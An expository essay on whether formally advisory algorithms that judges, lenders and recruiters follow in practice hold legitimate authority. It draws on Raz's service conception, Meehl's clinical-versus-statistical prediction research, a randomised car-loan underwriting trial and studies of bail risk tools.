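# Is an algorithm's de facto binding force legitimate when it outperforms human judges?

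## What does it mean for an algorithm's advice to bind, and what would make that legitimate?

An advisory algorithm produces a score or recommendation about a case, but a human formally makes the decision. Courts consult such tools when deciding who stays in jail before trial and who gets parole. Hospitals use them to allocate care, lenders to grant or refuse loans, and employers to screen applicants. Some of the tools use machine learning to find patterns in large sets of past cases, while others only add up points on a checklist. Lazar (2024) argues in *Automatic Authorities* that many of the same ethical and political issues arise whether a system uses a deep neural network or a simple regression.

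Officials are formally free to disagree with these tools, but in practice they often come to follow them as if they had no choice. Where a tool predicts better than the official, a defender of this practice can ask why the tool shouldn't settle the matter. Whether greater accuracy is enough to justify that is a question about authority as well as statistics, and we need to define some terms before answering it.

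### How advice comes to bind

Suppose a judge is deciding bail for an arrested man whose trial is months away. She must choose whether he waits for it at home or in jail. Her screen shows a risk score, which estimates how likely he is to miss his court date or commit a crime if released. It also shows a recommendation, either "release" or "detain". The law lets her depart from the recommendation (an override) whenever she likes, but she seldom does.

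No rule makes her comply, but several pressures push her to. The recommendation is already on the form as the default, and she can accept it with a click but has to write a paragraph of reasons to reject it. She has a few minutes for each defendant, and following the tool is the quickest way through the list. The court's managers bought the tool to make bail decisions more consistent, and they expect her decisions to match it most of the time. If she releases a man against the advice and he then hurts someone, she takes the blame alone.

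*Artificial Intelligence, Government Decisions and Legitimate Authority*, by the Canadian legal scholar Cyr, adds to these pressures some effects of automation: automation bias (the habit of trusting a machine's output over other evidence), complacency, and the slow loss of the skills an official needs to disagree well. The strength of each pressure will vary between courthouses. But none of them is evidence that the recommendation is right, and they would push the judge just as hard towards a bad tool's advice.

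An algorithm's output has *de facto* binding force when it is formally advisory but officials treat it as settling what they do, whatever they believe about it. We assume from here on that the bail recommendation has this force. It differs from what political philosophers call *de facto* authority. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004), a state is a *de facto* authority if it keeps public order and people generally obey it because many of them, or at least its officials, believe it has the right to command. The bail judge need not believe that her software has any such right. She may think it mediocre and follow it anyway because it is late in the day and nine people are still waiting.

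### Accuracy, compliance and legitimacy

Arguments about these tools tend to conflate three questions: whether the tool is accurate, whether people follow it, and whether it ought to bind them. Researchers can study the first by comparing forecasts with outcomes, which is harder than it sounds, and the second by counting overrides. Judges may never open an accurate tool, yet follow a poor one in nearly every case.

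Even if a tool is accurate and judges follow it faithfully, whether its advice can legitimately bind them remains an open question. Imagine a court clerk with better judgment than any judge who starts signing release orders on his own initiative. Even if every order were correct, he would have no authority to sign them. *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2022) makes the general point that justifying a decision on its merits addresses only its substance, not how the powerful reached it or whether they had the authority to make it.

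The word "legitimate" has two established uses. Many theorists outside political philosophy, following the sociologist Max Weber, call an authority legitimate when the people under it generally accept it. In that sense, the bail tool becomes legitimate once judges, defendants and the public go along with it, which a good survey could establish. Most political philosophers call an authority legitimate when it is justified, whatever people think of it. *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (2024) uses the word in this second sense, defining legitimacy as a relation between two parties that specifies when one may permissibly hold power over the other. From here on, "legitimate" means justified. Acceptance can't substitute for justification, especially because the default settings and crowded court lists described above could lead people to accept almost anything.

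*Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* also criticizes a second confusion, in which writers on automated decisions equate legitimacy with accuracy, expertise, efficiency or fairness. Accuracy could still be relevant, and a sufficiently accurate tool may rightfully bind the officials it advises. But anyone who thinks so needs to argue that officials should follow a tool's recommendations because it is better at the task, and can't establish this just by defining legitimacy as accuracy.

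One gap the argument has to bridge is between theoretical and practical authority. A theoretical authority gives people reasons to believe something. A doctor's diagnosis, for example, is a reason to think that you have the disease, but what you do about it remains up to you. A practical authority gives people reasons to act that replace some of the reasons they would otherwise have acted on. An employer who sets the hours of work, for example, is requiring staff to arrive at a certain time, not just advising them to.

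The bail judge's screen combines a prediction with a recommendation. The score estimates how often defendants like this one fail to appear, and if the tool is reliable, she has good reason to believe it. But the recommendation to detain also requires somebody to decide how much risk is too much, which data about past defendants can't settle alone. A judge who treats the tool as a theoretical authority considers the score and then decides for herself. Once the recommendation binds her in practice, she is treating the tool as a practical authority, and its forecasting record alone doesn't explain why she should.

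### Raz's service conception

Philosophers disagree about what could justify practical authority. Consent theorists such as A. John Simmons and Leslie Green hold that nobody may impose duties on another person without that person's consent, so on their view a bail tool's accuracy is almost irrelevant. Functionalists justify the state's rule as necessary to ends so urgent that it may pursue them without anyone's consent, such as a minimally just social order. It would be hard to argue that a particular piece of court software is necessary in that way.

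The legal philosopher Joseph Raz's account of authority is the most favourable to an accurate algorithm, because it makes performance central. Raz was answering Robert Paul Wolff's anarchist argument, made in 1970, that a rational person must always act on her own moral assessment, so doing something because an authority commands it is always a failure of duty. Raz replied that people who insist on their own judgment sometimes act worse by their own standards. In *The Problem of Authority*, a later defence of the theory, Raz states the problem as how subjecting one's will to another's could ever be justified, and concedes that many readers found his solution too thin to be plausible.

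His solution is the service conception, which holds that authority is justified by helping its subjects act on reasons they already have. It consists of three theses, and a separate condition limits them.

The *dependence thesis* is that an authority should base its directives on reasons that already apply to the people it directs and that bear on what they are to do. For a bail judge, the reasons that apply before she sees the algorithm's recommendation include the defendant's liberty, the safety of other people and the court's need for him to return. A recommendation meets the thesis if it rests on these reasons, but not if it rests on, say, the county's wish to keep its jail full.

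According to the *pre-emption thesis*, a directive, once it exists, replaces some of the subject's own reasons, whereas ordinary advice is only weighed alongside them. Raz describes this as a combination of two reasons. One is a reason to do what the directive requires because of its source, regardless of its content. The other is a reason *not to act on* certain competing considerations, even good ones. Pre-emption can have a limited scope. In the Stanford entry's example, a manager's instructions displace an employee's thoughts about efficiency but not the thought that the task is dangerous. Suppose, then, that the bail recommendation is "release" and that it has authority over the question of risk. The judge doesn't act on her hunch that this man looks like trouble, even as a minor consideration. She can still act on her discovery that the clerk has attached another man's file, because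 nobody gave the tool authority over that.

Under Raz's *normal justification thesis*, one party normally has authority over another if the second would probably conform better to her own reasons by treating the first party's directives as binding than by working from those reasons directly. To apply this to the bail judge, we compare how she would do over many cases with and without the tool. Suppose she would decide 70 cases in every 100 as her reasons require on her own, and 78 by following the tool's recommendations. Of the 22 cases the tool gets wrong, she would have got 10 right. If she can't tell in advance which 10 those are, she does better to follow the tool every time. On Raz's view, the tool then has authority over her, which means that its recommendations bind her even when they are mistaken, and she can't set one aside just because it seems wrong.

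Under the thesis, advice binds only those who would do better by following it, and only on the matters where they would. A colleague who gets 85 cases in 100 right by herself has no duty to follow the same recommendations. Raz applied this reasoning to governments too, and doubted that any state has all the authority it claims. The thesis also requires that following the advice lead to decisions that better fit the judge's reasons. Forecasting more accurately than the judge is not enough to show that a tool meets this requirement.

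The last requirement is the *independence condition*, which *The Service Conception* lists separately from the normal justification thesis. Authority is justified only where deciding correctly matters more than deciding for oneself. The Stanford entry imagines government psychologists who could pick better friends for a man than he picks for himself. He would have better friendships, but it would still be better that he chose. Bail is a less obvious case, since the judge is deciding about someone else's liberty and her own self-expression counts for little. But one might think that a person should go to jail only if another person has actually considered the matter and decided it. Cyr has decisions like this in mind when he says that, for some choices, being right matters less than having a responsible moral agent make them and take their meaning seriously. He adds that decisions belong to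 this class because people put them there, not by nature. If he is right, no study of the tool's performance could establish whether the condition holds for bail, and a society would have to decide that itself.

### Whose authority, and over whom

A bail decision involves at least four parties whose positions differ. The advice binds the judge, and the reasons that count for her are those of her office. The court system chose the tool, sets the level of risk at which it recommends "detain", and could stop using it at any time. The tool's maker chose the data and the outcome to predict, and probably knows most about where the tool goes wrong, but will never meet the people it scores. The defendant has the most to lose, and he receives only the judge's order, not the tool's advice.

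Applied to the recommendation, Raz's test covers only whether the *judge* would act better on the reasons that apply to her by deferring. The defendant's position raises the question of whether those who rule are justified in issuing directives and enforcing them by coercion, regardless of whether anybody has a duty to obey. The Stanford entry treats this as a distinct concept of authority. It could be true both that the judge ought to follow the recommendation and that the defendant has a sound complaint against the system that holds him.

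It is also not obvious that the tool is one of the parties. Lazar suggests that one party very likely has power over another if it can substantially affect the other, could have done otherwise, and is not under some other agent's effective control. He allows that a system might qualify if it learns for itself and runs too fast and at too large a scale for its owners to control. A bail score that applies a fixed formula clearly does not qualify, and Lazar thinks that with such systems people are really subject to whoever put them in place. A tool issues no commands of its own, so any force its output has may belong to the institution that adopts it. *The Death of the Legal Author* (Rabanos and Spaić, 2026) recounts a similar case from Porto Alegre, where an ordinance that ChatGPT wrote for a councillor in 2023 became law because the city council passed it.

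## How strong is the evidence that statistical rules beat clinicians, underwriters and recruiters?

Researchers have been comparing the predictions of statistical rules and human experts for about a century, mostly using formulas much simpler than today's software. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) traces these comparisons back to 1928, when the sociologist Burgess published a study of 3,000 parolees from Illinois prisons. For each parolee, Burgess counted how many of 21 facts, such as the type of crime and the number of earlier offences, were favourable. Three prison psychiatrists made their own forecasts. They were slightly better than the count at predicting who would succeed on parole, but much worse at predicting who would fail. They also left many cases undecided, whereas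 the count produced a forecast for every parolee.

### Gathering facts and combining them

The American psychologist Paul Meehl collected about 20 such comparisons in his 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*. He distinguished gathering facts about a person from combining those facts into a forecast, two steps that people tend to confuse. His question was about the second step, which either a person or a statistical rule can do.

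In *clinical prediction*, a person combines the facts by informal judgment. The name comes from psychiatry, but it also covers a bail judge who reads a file and forms a view of the defendant, or a recruiter who assesses a candidate after an interview. In *statistical prediction*, a fixed rule or fitted model combines the facts, so the same facts always yield the same forecast. Psychologists also call this mechanical or actuarial prediction.

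Clinical and statistical prediction can both use either test scores or impressions. A psychiatrist who looks over a sheet of test scores and forms an impression is making a clinical prediction from numbers. A formula can also work on impressions. In 1941 a researcher named Wittman built a scale to predict how patients with schizophrenia would respond to electroshock therapy. Most of its 30 items called for clinical judgment, including whether a patient's character was more "anal" than "oral". Wittman also set the weights by judgment, based on earlier studies, rather than fitting them to data. The scale was correct for 90% of the patients who went into remission, while the hospital's psychiatrists, who conferred before treatment, were correct for 52%. Grove and Meehl point out that the psychiatrists' figure is probably too high, because the hospital's own therapy staff also judged the outcomes.

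So the claim that rules beat experts is narrower than it sounds. Experts may still be better observers, and a formula may depend on what they observe.

Accounts of Meehl's original count differ over one study, by Hovey and Stauffacher, the only one he scored as a win for the clinicians. A critic soon showed that its statistics were inflated, and Grove and Meehl count it as a tie. On their scoring, the statistical method won or tied in every study.

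### What the larger reviews found

The most thorough review, *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000), covers 136 studies of health and human behaviour that compared people's forecasts with those made by formulas. The outcomes included diagnoses, parole violations and the bankruptcy of firms. On average, the formulas were about 10% more accurate. They were substantially more accurate in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis, and people were substantially more accurate in 6% to 16%. In the rest, the two were about equally accurate.

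Grove and Meehl had already tallied the same 136 studies. The formula won in 64, the clinician won in 8, and the two were about equal in 64. They counted a difference as a win only if it was at least as large as the gap between 50% and 60% correct. The formula therefore won in 47% of the studies and the clinician in 6%, which are the ends of the two ranges that favour the formula most. At the other ends, the formula clearly wins about twice as often as it clearly loses, instead of eight times as often.

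How to count the ties depends on the purpose of the comparison. Grove and Meehl would count them in the formula's favor, since a formula usually costs less than a meeting of professionals. That is sensible for a hospital director with a budget. But a tie doesn't support giving a formula authority over a professional, because Raz's test requires that she do better by following it than by using her own judgment.

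On the other hand, the clinicians in most of these studies had all the information used in the formula and more, and they never had less. In a 1943 study, college counsellors predicted new students' grades after reading an eight-page personal record and several sets of test results and then interviewing each student. The equation used two numbers, an aptitude score and the high-school record. It predicted women's grades about as well as the counsellors did, and men's grades better.

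Grove and colleagues found that clinicians did worse relative to mechanical methods when the data included a clinical interview, even though professionals tend to prize interviews. They also found that mechanical methods kept their advantage whatever the task and however experienced the judges were.

*The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project* (Ægisdóttir, White and colleagues, 2006) looked only at predictions by mental health practitioners. Across 67 studies spanning 56 years, statistical methods were somewhat more accurate overall. In the most stringent set of studies, the gain was 13%. That is close to the other review's 10%, but unlike in that review, the size of the gain depended on circumstances, including the type of prediction and the amount of information available. Either average is therefore a poor guide to how a particular tool will perform in a particular hospital or court.

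Such an average can hide a lot, as medical diagnosis shows. *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules* (2015) concludes from a limited number of studies that these rules, which estimate whether a patient has a disease, are rarely superior to a doctor's judgment. The differences probably arise because the rule and the doctor use different thresholds for judging that a patient is ill. Suppose that 100 people arrive with chest pain. A doctor sends 40 of them home and misses nobody who is seriously ill, while a rule would send 60 home and miss one. Whether the doctor or the rule did better depends on how bad it is to miss that patient compared with putting 19 more healthy people through unnecessary tests, which can't be determined by counting correct forecasts.

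All of these reviews also predate the AI systems that hospitals and firms now use, and we can't safely assume that results for one apply to the other. Meehl's formulas worked on facts that somebody else had collected. A system that reads the scan or questions the patient collects some of the facts itself, so researchers have to test it separately. It also matters whether they compare it with doctors on real patients or on written cases, because whoever wrote up a case has already picked out the facts worth mentioning, which is a large part of a doctor's work.

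### Choosing employees and students

Hiring and university admissions are in some ways a better test, because employers and universities choose between people using detailed files and can later see how those they chose turned out. *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions* (Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues, 2013) covers 17 studies with 25 separate samples. In each study, experts judged applicants and a formula combined largely the same information. The experts generally knew the job and the organisation well.

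The table gives the average correlation between each kind of forecast and the actual outcome. A correlation of 0 means the forecast was useless, and 1 means it was perfect.

| Outcome | Formula | Expert judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Job performance | .44 | .28 |
| Advancement at work | .42 | .36 |
| Performance in training | .31 | .16 |
| Grade point average | .58 | .48 |
| Other academic results | .47 | .46 |

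The absolute gap is widest for job performance, where the formula's correlation is more than 50% higher than the experts'. The gap nearly disappears for academic results other than grades, such as finishing the degree, although the experts' figure there comes from only 161 students.

The formula's column calls for some caution because a formula fitted to one group of applicants picks up some of that group's chance patterns, so it tends to do a little worse on the next group. Kuncel and colleagues corrected for this in more than one way. Under the strictest correction, the formula's advantage disappeared for two of the five outcomes, though the experts did not outperform it on any of them. Experts did outperform the formula in individual studies. In one sample of 38 students, faculty ratings correlated .74 with later achievement, compared with .54 for the formula.

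Even the statistical rules are only modestly accurate. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the differences between people that a forecast accounts for. For job performance, the formula accounts for about 19% and the experts for about 8%. A recruiter who follows the formula will do better over a year of hiring but will still be wrong about many people.

### Why a model of the judge can beat the judge

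A short equation can outdo somebody who knows the job and has met the applicant, partly because people are bad at weighting facts in their heads. Meehl compared the task to adding up a supermarket bill. Nobody looks over a full trolley and guesses that it comes to about $17. We let the till add it up, and we would be even more willing to do so if the prices combined in some complicated way.

The other part is that people don't apply their own weights consistently. The psychologist Lewis Goldberg showed this in 1970 with 29 clinicians, who had to tell from a personality questionnaire whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. For each clinician, he fitted an equation to predict that clinician's judgments, without using the correct diagnoses. Each of the 29 equations was more accurate than the clinician whose judgments it was fitted to.

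An invented example shows how that is possible. An admissions tutor rates applicants out of 100 from a test score and their school grades. The best forecast would weight the test and grades equally, but in her past ratings she gave the test 60% of the weight on average and the grades 40%, which is a little off. Her ratings also vary by up to ten points from file to file, depending on how tired she is or whom she has just read about.

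She has one place left and three applicants.

| Applicant | Test | Grades | Best forecast | Tutor's usual weights | Drift | Tutor's actual rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 80 | 70 | 75 | 76 | −9 | 67 |
| Ben | 60 | 80 | 70 | 68 | 0 | 68 |
| Cal | 70 | 60 | 65 | 66 | +6 | 72 |

The tutor admits Cal, the weakest of the three applicants. An equation that used her usual weights, including their mistakes, would have selected Ana. The equation keeps what the tutor knows about tests and grades but applies the same weights to every applicant.

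Over many applicants the effect follows from a simple multiplication. If the drift has nothing to do with how students later perform, then

accuracy of the judge = accuracy of her model × her consistency,

where each term is a correlation, and consistency means how closely her actual ratings track her own model. Say that the model correlates .50 with later marks and her ratings correlate .80 with the model. Then her ratings correlate only .40 with later marks. Since nobody's consistency is perfect, the model comes out ahead.

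What looks like drift might be insight. Perhaps the tutor marked Cal up because of something in his letter that no equation would capture, in which case removing the drift would throw away knowledge as well as error. Researchers can check this by testing whether the part of a judgment that the equation doesn't explain still helps to predict the outcome. According to Kuncel and colleagues, it typically helps very little or not at all.

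In 1974 the psychologist Robyn Dawes and Bernard Corrigan took the argument further, reporting that even randomly chosen weights did as well as weights copied from expert judges. Random weights can work when each variable is counted in the right direction and the equation treats everyone identically. This would also explain why Burgess could do so well by counting. Grove and Meehl therefore think Goldberg's result is less remarkable than it first appears. They also note that the gap between clinicians and their models is numerically small, although 15 studies have reproduced it.

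A statistical rule can beat a professional mainly because the professional is inconsistent, even if the rule reflects no deep understanding of the people it scores. This makes the superiority of rules easier to believe but also less impressive. An organisation that doesn't want to defer to a vendor's software could get some of the same benefit by having its own staff agree on weights and apply them consistently, as Kuncel and colleagues suggest for employers with too few applicants to fit a formula.

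Practice seems to help less. In an earlier study by Goldberg, judges learned immediately whether each of 861 judgments was right, yet they were still much less accurate than an equation that weighted four variables equally. Most professionals get far less feedback than that.

### The broken leg

Meehl himself gave the best-known example of a case where a person should overrule the formula. A sociologist has an equation that predicts who will go to the cinema on a given night, and it gives Professor X an 84% chance of going this Friday. Then the sociologist learns that the professor has broken his leg and is immobilised in a hip cast. It would be absurd to stay with 84%. The equation has no variable for broken legs because they are too rare.

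Each broken-leg fact is rare, but there are a great many different ones, and together they could affect a fair number of cases, so a defender of formulas can't dismiss them for being rare. A bail judge who discovers that the clerk has attached another man's file has found one, and she ought to act on it.

People often think they have found a "broken leg", an unusual fact that justifies overriding the formula. Grove and Meehl argue from simple arithmetic that most of these findings must be mistaken. Suppose a clinician and a formula each make 100 yes-or-no predictions and agree on 80. They score the same on those 80. In each of the other 20, one is right and the other wrong, so a clinician who was right in 12 of them would finish four ahead. Studies hardly ever find clinicians ahead, so their departures from the formula can't generally be right more often than wrong.

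The argument is sound, but it proves less than its tone suggests. In about half of the 136 studies, the two methods did about equally well. The same arithmetic implies that the departures in those studies were right about as often as they were wrong, so forbidding them would have gained little.

Grove and Meehl also see a complication in their own reasoning. A clinician may disagree with a formula because she has noticed something special, or merely because she weights the ordinary facts badly and inconsistently. The comparisons don't separate these two kinds of disagreement. Her genuine broken-leg exceptions may usually be right, but the errors from many careless ones may hide their benefit. A ban on exceptions might then even lower her accuracy, if she gave up the good ones and kept making her ordinary errors. When they wrote, Grove and Meehl knew of no study that had tested this, and they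 thought it was among the most important questions for research.

They advised departing from the formula only for very strong reasons. The broken leg qualifies because anyone can see the cast and its effect on a person's plans for the evening is undisputed. A parole board's belief that a prisoner has "turned a corner" is a weaker reason, because the board may be wrong both about whether he has changed and about whether such changes last.

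People overestimate their skill at spotting exceptions because they remember selectively. A parole board recalls the man it released against the odds who went on to do well, but it is less likely to keep a list of the cases it got wrong and the formula would have got right. Many professionals never learn how their decisions turned out.

A formula's overall accuracy matters even for a single defendant, so long as the judge can't tell whether this is one of the cases that the formula gets wrong. A common objection is that the defendant is an individual and not an average. Grove and Meehl answer with a prisoner whom a dictator forces to play Russian roulette. He can choose a revolver with one bullet in six chambers or one with five. He will play only once, but he would still be mad to ignore the odds.

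But a real defendant's odds are harder to determine than those of a revolver, because he belongs to many groups at once, each with its own failure rate. Grove and Meehl use the example of Meehl's own chance of dying within a year, which rose or fell as they considered his age of 75, his damaged heart valve and his five-mile daily walk. Each figure was correct for some group. A risk score gives the rate for the group defined by the facts its designers chose.

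### A randomised test in lending

Most of the evidence so far comes from researchers who compared forecasts on paper. In *Rise of the Machines*, Jansen, Nguyen and Shams (2025) studied actual lending decisions. A large American car-loan company had introduced software that could do the whole job of an underwriter, the employee who decides whether to lend and on what terms. The company kept its human underwriters and randomly assigned each new application to either a human or the software. It assigned about 2 million applications this way, which led to some 140,000 loans.

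The software's loans earned 10.2% more profit than the human underwriters' loans. According to 2021 slides by Jansen and colleagues, the underwriters' loans returned a profit of 26.4%, and the software's returned 2.7 percentage points more. Borrowers were also 1.6 percentage points less likely to default on the software's loans, a relative drop of 6.8%.

Random assignment rules out the most obvious objection, that the software had easier applications. It doesn't show whether the applicants rejected by either side would have repaid, because they never received the loans. The same missing data is a much bigger problem in studies of bail.

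The reason the software did better is less clear. People and software performed about equally well on simple, low-risk loans, but the software's advantage grew as the loans became riskier and more complex. This fits the idea that people struggle to weigh many facts at once. But the underwriters may also have been pursuing something other than the lender's profit. Lenders bid against each other for these loans, and an underwriter who wants to win can offer terms that are too generous. This lender placed restrictions on high-risk borrowers who wanted more than 125% of the car's value, and the human underwriters made a cluster of risky loans just under that limit. After three years, the default rate for loans in that range was 8 percentage points lower for the software's loans than for the underwriters'.

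In her discussion of *Rise of the Machines*, Indarte (2021) therefore asks how much of the gain comes from better incentives and how much from better processing of information. To the extent that the gain comes from incentives, we can learn little from the experiment about how well an underwriter *could* judge a loan, and the lender might close part of the gap by changing what it rewards underwriters for.

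The software in this experiment also replaced the underwriters, whereas a bail tool advises a judge. The company never tested what its staff would have decided if they had seen the software's recommendations. Jansen and colleagues' slides cite a 2020 study by Costello and others, which found that adding human discretion to a machine's recommendations improved on them slightly. This is a reason not to assume that people should be removed from a decision whenever software outperforms them.

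Finally, the software's loans carried interest rates 0.44 percentage points higher than the human underwriters' loans, which is part of the reason profits rose. A borrower might welcome the lower risk of default and still resent paying extra because a lottery sent his application to the software. The software outperformed the underwriters by the company's measure of a good loan, which was profit, but the borrower never agreed to that measure.

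## Do algorithms make better bail decisions than judges?

The car-loan company could randomly assign each application to a person or to software. But researchers who study bail usually have to work with decisions that judges have already made, and those decisions determine which outcomes can be observed. If a defendant is jailed until his trial, nobody finds out whether he would have come to court if released. This is called the *selective labels problem*, where a "label" is the recorded outcome that an algorithm learns to predict.

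### The outcomes nobody sees

Suppose a judge hears 100 cases, releases 70 defendants and jails 30. Court records show that 14 of the 70 missed a hearing. An algorithm would also release 70 people, but it would jail ten whom she released and release ten whom she jailed.

Court records show that six of the ten defendants she released missed court, so the algorithm would have prevented six missed hearings by jailing those ten. But nobody knows how many of the ten she jailed would have missed court if released. If two would have, the algorithm's total is 14 − 6 + 2 = 10 missed hearings, four fewer than the judge's. If six would have, the totals are equal. If nine would have, the algorithm's total is three higher than the judge's.

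One solution is to assume that the ten defendants in jail would behave like released defendants with the same age, charge and criminal record. If three in ten of those released defendants missed court, the algorithm's total comes to 11. But the judge met the people she jailed and may have learned things that appear in no database, such as one defendant's plan to leave the state. If she often has reasons like that, the people she jailed are riskier than the released defendants with the same records, and this method makes the algorithm look better than it is.

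A better method compares lenient judges with strict ones. In a large courthouse, which judge hears a case depends mostly on who is working that day, so both kinds of judge see a similar mix of defendants. Researchers call this quasi-random assignment. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants, and 18 miss court. A strict judge releases 80 of 100, and 14 miss court. The strict judge prevented four missed hearings by jailing ten more people.

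The algorithm then picks ten more people to jail from the 90 whom the lenient judge released. Their outcomes are on record, so nobody has to guess what a jailed person would have done. If seven of the ten missed court, the algorithm chose better than the strict judge.

This comparison assumes that the lenient judge isn't unusually good at spotting the worst risks in person. If he were, the algorithm would benefit from his skill, because it starts from the list he has already screened. The method can also show only what happens when a court jails more people, not what would happen if it released those whom even its most lenient judges keep in jail.

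### The New York simulation

*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017) applied this method to 758,027 defendants arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. The paper appeared in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in 2018 and is still the main evidence that an algorithm could beat bail judges.

New York law required judges to consider only whether a defendant would return to court, so the researchers trained their main algorithm to predict failure to appear. For convenience, they call this outcome "crime", including in their headline results.

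The algorithm used gradient-boosted decision trees. A decision tree sorts defendants with a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the defendant has missed court before. Boosting builds many small trees one after another, fitting each to the errors left by the earlier ones, and adds up their results. Its inputs were the defendant's current charge, criminal record and age. The researchers then tested the algorithm on about 111,000 cases they had kept out of its training.

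The algorithm predicted that 62.6% of the riskiest 1% of defendants would miss court if released, yet judges released 48.5% of them. Of those released, 56.3% missed court, and 62.7% went on to commit other new crimes. These outcomes suggest that the judges did not know anything about these people that the algorithm didn't.

The evidence counts against another possible explanation, that the judges understood the risk but hated to jail anyone. If that were so, stricter judges would start by jailing the riskiest people whom lenient judges release. Kleinberg and colleagues divided the judges into five groups by leniency. The most lenient group released 82.9% of defendants, and the next group released 6.6 percentage points fewer. All of the additional people jailed by the second group could have come from the riskiest 12% of defendants, but only a third did. The rest came from throughout the range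 of risk, including people who were very likely to return to court.

These judges jailed 6.6 percentage points more of their defendants than the most lenient group did, and reduced missed court dates by 9.9%. If they had jailed the additional defendants in order of predicted risk, they could have achieved the same reduction with an increase of only 2.8 points. This is the study's most reliable result because the comparison involves only defendants who were actually released.

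The famous figures come from a more ambitious simulation, in which the algorithm decides every case. It could have released the same share of defendants as the judges and reduced crime, measured as missed court dates, by 24.7%, or kept crime the same and jailed about 42% fewer people. Out of 1,000 defendants, the judges would release about 736, of whom roughly 112 would miss court. If the algorithm chose which 736 to release, about 84 would miss court. Alternatively, it could keep the number who miss court at 112 and cut the number jailed from 264 to around 153.

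To get these numbers, the researchers had to estimate how jailed defendants would have behaved if released, using the outcomes of similar defendants who were released. This carries the risks described above. They checked how wrong the estimates would have to be to overturn the result, and found similar gains even under fairly extreme assumptions. That is reassuring, but the exact percentages are less certain than they look.

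Kleinberg and colleagues also report that the algorithm could achieve these gains while reducing the percentage of African-Americans and Hispanics in jail. Race was not among its inputs, but excluding race doesn't guarantee a fair result, because other inputs can be correlated with it. The reduction depends on how a court sets up the rule, and a court might care about several measures of fairness. The algorithm also reduced every category of crime the researchers checked, including violent crime, so it did not reduce missed hearings by allowing more serious crime.

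Kleinberg and colleagues trained a second algorithm to predict how likely the judges were to release each person. Releasing people in that order, most likely first, produced better results than the judges' real decisions, just as Goldberg's model of clinicians did better than the clinicians. The judges' main problem therefore seems to have been inconsistency.

One objection is that judges may have had aims that the algorithm doesn't account for. The economist Ashesh Rambachan addressed this problem by analyzing the same New York data with weaker assumptions about what judges want. He estimates that at least 20% of judges make "systematic prediction mistakes" about the risk of misconduct, as Courthouse News reported. This is a much more cautious claim than that the algorithm outperforms judges as a whole. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), reviewing research on AI in criminal courts in *Man and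 Machine*, add that Rambachan found a clear gain from replacing judges' decisions only where they make such mistakes. Whether replacing *all* of their decisions would be an improvement depended on how one weighs jail against misconduct.

No New York judge saw this algorithm's scores. Kleinberg and colleagues built it for the study and say its gains show how much room there is for improvement, not what a court would get by installing it. They expected a real tool to advise judges, who might not follow it. The judges whom the algorithm outperformed already had a simple tool, a six-item checklist that gave them a release recommendation.

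The result also holds beyond one city. A similar simulation used data on 151,461 felony defendants from 40 large urban counties and counted new arrests as well as missed court dates. Using the algorithm would have either reduced crime by 18.8% or put 24.5% fewer people in jail.

### What happens when judges overrule a tool

To learn whether judges improve on an algorithm's advice, we need evidence from courts where judges receive it, not a simulation of an unused algorithm. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied a large mid-Atlantic city where judges had long received a risk score with a recommendation to release or detain. The judges paid attention to the recommendation, since release rates dropped sharply at the score where it switched from "release" to "detain". But they often overrode it, both to jail people with low scores and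 to release people with high ones.

A judge might override the tool because she thinks it is wrong about a defendant, or because she wants to release more people than it recommends. Only the first kind of override tests her skill at prediction. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the tool at that judge's own release rate. Suppose she releases 70 of every 100 defendants, and 12 of those 70 miss court or commit a new offence. The researchers estimate how many would have done so if she had released the 70 defendants the tool scored as lowest risk. If the estimate is 10, the two extra cases are due to her choice of defendants, since the number released is the same.

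Some of the people with the lowest scores were in jail, so the selective labels problem applies here too. The researchers estimated the missing outcomes by extrapolating from the pattern across judges of differing leniency. Several ways of extrapolating gave similar results.

On average, the judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the tool would have done alone, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of all the judges could have done at least as well by choosing at random which recommendations to override. Angelova and colleagues report the same 90/10 split in the version accepted by the *Review of Economic Studies*, and add that the judges who outperformed the tool also beat it on fairness.

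The good judges were similar to the others in demographics, politics and years of experience, but they were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. Some were lenient and others were strict. They overrode the tool about as often as their colleagues did, and for defendants with similar recorded details.

The better and weaker judges differed in how they used information that the tool didn't have. Angelova and colleagues used the recorded facts to build a model of each group's usual decisions. The weaker judges did worse than the model of their own decisions, as Goldberg's clinicians had. The better judges outperformed their model, so they must have been using real knowledge when they departed from their usual decisions.

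In a survey, the better judges said they gave more importance than weaker judges did to a defendant's mental health, substance abuse and financial resources when deciding whether to set money bail. Weaker judges put far more weight on demographic factors such as race. They also gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which predicts little, and too little to aggravating risk factors, which are much more predictive. After a defendant in another case was arrested for serious violence while on release, weaker judges became much more likely to jail unrelated low-risk defendants.

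The better judges were also more likely to order counselling or addiction treatment, and less likely to require money bail. This might be part of why the defendants they released did well. If so, their advantage comes partly from helping people behave, not just from predicting who will.

These findings bear on a question Grove and Meehl considered important, whether a ban on exceptions would prevent good ones as well as bad. In this city, a ban would have improved on most judges' decisions and worsened those of a few. The evidence that some judges beat the tool is fairly good, but the account of how they do it rests on very few people. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, the study covered 62 judges, so the top tenth is about six.

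### The tools that courts actually use

Most risk tools in American courts are much simpler than the New York algorithm. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found only one advanced machine-learning system in use in this field, at Pennsylvania's parole board. The rest are mostly older statistical formulas, and many are essentially points systems.

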